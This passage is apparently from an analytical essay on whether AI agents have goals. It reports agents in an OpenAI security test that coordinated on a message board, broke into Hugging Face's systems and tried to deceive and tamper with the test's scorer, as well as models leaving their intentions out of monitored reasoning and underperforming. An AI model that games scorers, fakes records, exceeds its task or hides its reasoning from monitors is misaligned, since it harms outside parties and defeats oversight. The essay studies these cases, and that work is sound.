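Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest of five make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17.4 centimetres, but its actual towers average 16.8. Its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75. Another model might build equally tall towers and score 1 because it measures blocks too poorly to build taller ones.

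Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when it also had to build than when it only had to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement without taking them.

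The scores also differed from how well the models did the task. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building an arrangement specified for it, but did no better than other models when it had to work out the arrangement first, so its score was low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on that combined task but scored very high, because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. The models ranked similarly across four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking also largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

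In one experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers were well below what its measuring ability allowed.

A low score might still reflect a missing ability, such as seeing how the parts of a task fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general idea. They also ruled out the length of the text as the cause. They acknowledge that other goals could have interfered. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage a model from measuring a block 16 times. The score measures how fully the model pursued the goal in the prompt, but not which other goals it was pursuing.

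### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A year later, in July 2026, some agents put in far more effort than anyone had asked for. OpenAI was running a large security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. Hundreds of these agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to explain why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200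 used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The test's designers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass, and within hours of the board's first message they had found a way to work out the flags without exploiting anything. But they had also read a paper about the test, and concluded from it that a scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

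This is the best evidence for METR's conclusion. An agent that wanted only the answer would have had no reason to keep searching, because it already had the answer or could get it from the board. The continued search makes sense if the agents were trying to pass and believed that the scorer would catch them. The agents repeatedly wrote this belief down and had a traceable reason for holding it, so we don't have to invent it to save the explanation, as we might have to for a cricket at a loudspeaker.

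The messages support the same conclusion. In the day or so before the attack, most of the activity on the board was on projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and the attack grew out of this work. One agent that handed out many of the assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

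METR's third kind of evidence is the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting. The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents, all of which had joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
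| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program that the agent was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When asked for each agent's main reason, the AI system chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. METR thinks these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help and were hoping to find something interesting.

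The report states its conclusion cautiously and does not attach a probability to it. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators. Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question. I therefore put little weight on the difference between 97 and 89. The broader conclusion is more secure because it also rests on what the agents went on doing after they had the flags.

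### What stated reasoning can show

Unlike a tick or a wasp, a language model can write down its reasoning, but that reasoning does not directly show what causes its behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often changed their answers to match the hint, but their reasoning mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. If this is typical, the absence of a motive from an agent's reasoning is only weak evidence that the motive had no influence. Only 21 of METR's 100 agents gave helping others as a reason, but a wish to help, or simply a habit of going along with other agents, may have influenced many more.

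Reasons that do appear in a model's written reasoning are better evidence, though they can also mislead. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and didn't. But a model's reasoning becomes part of the text from which it produces its next action, so a written aim can influence what the agent does even if something else caused the model to write it. Researchers could test this as they tested the Sokoban network's plan, by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. If an agent still attacked after someone had replaced "this may reveal how the scorer works" with an irrelevant remark, the original sentence probably didn't lead to the attack.

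Training can also make the reasoning less candid. According to Summerfield and colleagues, when researchers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, the models appear to have learned to leave their intentions out of it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which is some reason to trust these transcripts more. The agents worked hard to disguise the record of their actions, but METR found that they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. They wrote openly that they were cheating, and often that the attack was outside the scope of their task, which suggests that they were not writing the reasoning to deceive a reader.

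### The comparison with ape language

In a paper written a year before the attack, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised claims that AI systems scheme, meaning that the systems covertly and strategically pursue goals that people do not want them to have. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many people took this as a sign of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace also hoped to show that a chimpanzee could learn language, but he recorded all the exchanges between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

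Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. Many of its claims rest on striking anecdotes, studies often lack control conditions, researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming, and they describe the results in language that assumes beliefs and intentions. In one often-repeated story, for instance, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

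They also ask whether some results depend on a menacing story. When researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut down, and it wavers, this sounds like a machine resisting its makers. The model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and mentioned that another was better.

The evidence from the attack on Hugging Face avoids some of these objections. Nobody had written a scenario that made breaking into the company the obvious next step, and METR counted how many agents took part instead of selecting a few alarming transcripts. But there was no control group, and because the investigators arrived after the event, they had not said beforehand what pattern of behaviour would support one motive over another.

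Terrace's discovery about the trainers is relevant here. An agent new to the message board could read hundreds of messages about fooling the scorer before it wrote anything about its own reasons. Other agents also gave it assignments and urged it to keep its promises. If its reasoning then mentioned the scorer, it might have been repeating what it had just read, much as Nim produced the sign his trainer had just suggested. The 97 agents out of 100 are therefore not 97 independent pieces of evidence. The earliest agents are better evidence because they began looking for ways to cheat before the board existed.

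Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster does not reveal his own desires or let us predict how he will behave off stage. This is a good reason for caution about invented scenarios, but it fits the attack poorly. An actor who burgles a real house has still committed burglary, even if he was in character. A role may likewise explain what the agents did, but if so, it governed their behaviour towards a real company.

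### Four explanations and how to separate them

A comment under Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, offers a simpler explanation. Perhaps the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. This depends on what "the task" means. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and faking a record of having used it would not follow those instructions. The explanation works better if the agents were trying to get a passing result.

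The way the agents weighed their own prospects partly supports that reading. One agent gave up a planned experiment on the scorer because it estimated a risk of more than 10 per cent of spoiling its own result. Another agreed to end its run early, with much of its budget left, so that others could learn from what happened. It had already seen its flag, so it believed the scorer would fail it anyway. We would expect both decisions from agents that valued their own scores. But in most cases agents shared their discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to themselves. Wanting a high score doesn't explain this unless they expected something in return from the board.

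The prompt to attack software may also have suggested a role, since a model trained on many stories about hackers could continue in that style, including the contempt for rules. The agents may also have copied one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it. The share rose steeply from about 20 per cent after one agent showed that part of the attack worked. Either imitation or a sensible interest in a promising method could explain this rise. One agent combined several of these explanations in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

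Experiments in a sealed copy of the setting could separate them:

| Proposed goal or cause | What it explains poorly | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the assigned task | The attempts to fake the record | Let agents report that a task is impossible, and see whether they do so or keep cheating |
| Getting a passing score | The free help to other agents | Tell agents that nobody will score the run, and see whether they lose interest in the scorer |
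| Playing a hacker | The detailed attention to how this test was scored | Set an equally impossible task in bookkeeping |
| Copying other agents | The search for a way to cheat before the board existed | Let agents work alone, or give them a board whose members refuse to attack |

The second experiment is a version of the devaluation test because it makes the score worthless without changing how the agent could get it. An agent that was after the score should stop trying to deceive the scorer at once. The test would work only if the agent believed the message that nobody will keep score, and an agent that has learned to suspect tests might not. The agent could also take the message as permission to try less hard, as the block-builder did with the discouraging prompt. The experimenters would therefore need a comparison group that received an equally discouraging message but was still scored.

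More than one explanation may be true. An agent might start looking for a way to cheat only when its task is impossible, and cheat on this scale only when it sees others doing so. Experiments that vary one condition at a time could miss this, so some should combine conditions, for example by giving agents impossible tasks and a board where other agents refuse to help. OpenAI has withdrawn the internal model even from its own researchers, so for now GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious candidate for these tests, although it took a much smaller part in the attack.

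### Did the agents want anything?

Whether these agents wanted to pass also depends on what wanting requires. In a 2023 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes a purely behavioural sense in which a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what the system feels or how it works inside. He argues that anything able to carry out long and difficult projects will tend to want things in this sense, because it will keep meeting unexpected obstacles and have to get back on course.

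This is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence, and the attack showed plenty of both. When one way of getting past the scorer failed, agents tried others, for days. Soares's sense also captures what mattered to Hugging Face, which had to deal with the persistence whatever its cause. It is less useful for deciding what the agents wanted. As far as METR could tell, they never got past the scorer they imagined, so there was no final outcome they reliably reached. Their efforts converged on getting a pass, learning about the scorer and gaining more access to computers, and each of these helped with the others.

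In work published in 2025, the psychologist Michael Tomasello sets a stricter condition, that an agent needs feedback control. The grid-walker seems to qualify at least loosely, because it sees its new position after each move and chooses again. The agents in the security test had no such feedback about their scores, since each run ended when the agent submitted its work. Some of them tried to get it by arranging for a message to reach the board when the scorer began to examine a finished run, so that other agents could learn how the scorer worked. Creating a way to find out how they would be judged goes beyond the steering of a torpedo. But feedback alone did not show what the torpedo was aiming at, and it does not show whether the agents were seeking the pass or the knowledge.

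Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) use interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, to examine what ChatGPT wants. This approach suits the evidence from the attack because it lets us weigh messages, reasoning and actions together without first finding a goal inside the network. The desire to pass explains the evidence as a whole well. Together with the false belief about the scorer, it explains why agents that had the answers kept working, which neither a love of hacking nor obedience to the instructions would explain.

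Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider the internal workings of language models. They ask separately whether the models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but find the evidence on action inconclusive. The grid study leaves a similar gap, since its probes found information about the goal square in the model's activity but did not show that this activity guides the moves.

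An interpretationist also has to say whether the system being interpreted is the model, a single run of it, or the whole group on the board. Summerfield and colleagues stress that a language model has no single identity and takes on whatever role the text gives it. The attack supports them to some extent. One agent read about what the others were doing, judged it malicious and decided to stay out. Another, asked whether the group should email a researcher to request access to data, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. Nearly all of these agents ran on the same weights and had the same kind of task, but the text each was working from had developed differently. "This agent was trying to pass the test" can therefore be well supported for hundreds of runs and false for the one that stayed out. "The model wants to pass tests" is a much larger claim, and a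 few days of one faulty test are a narrow basis for it.
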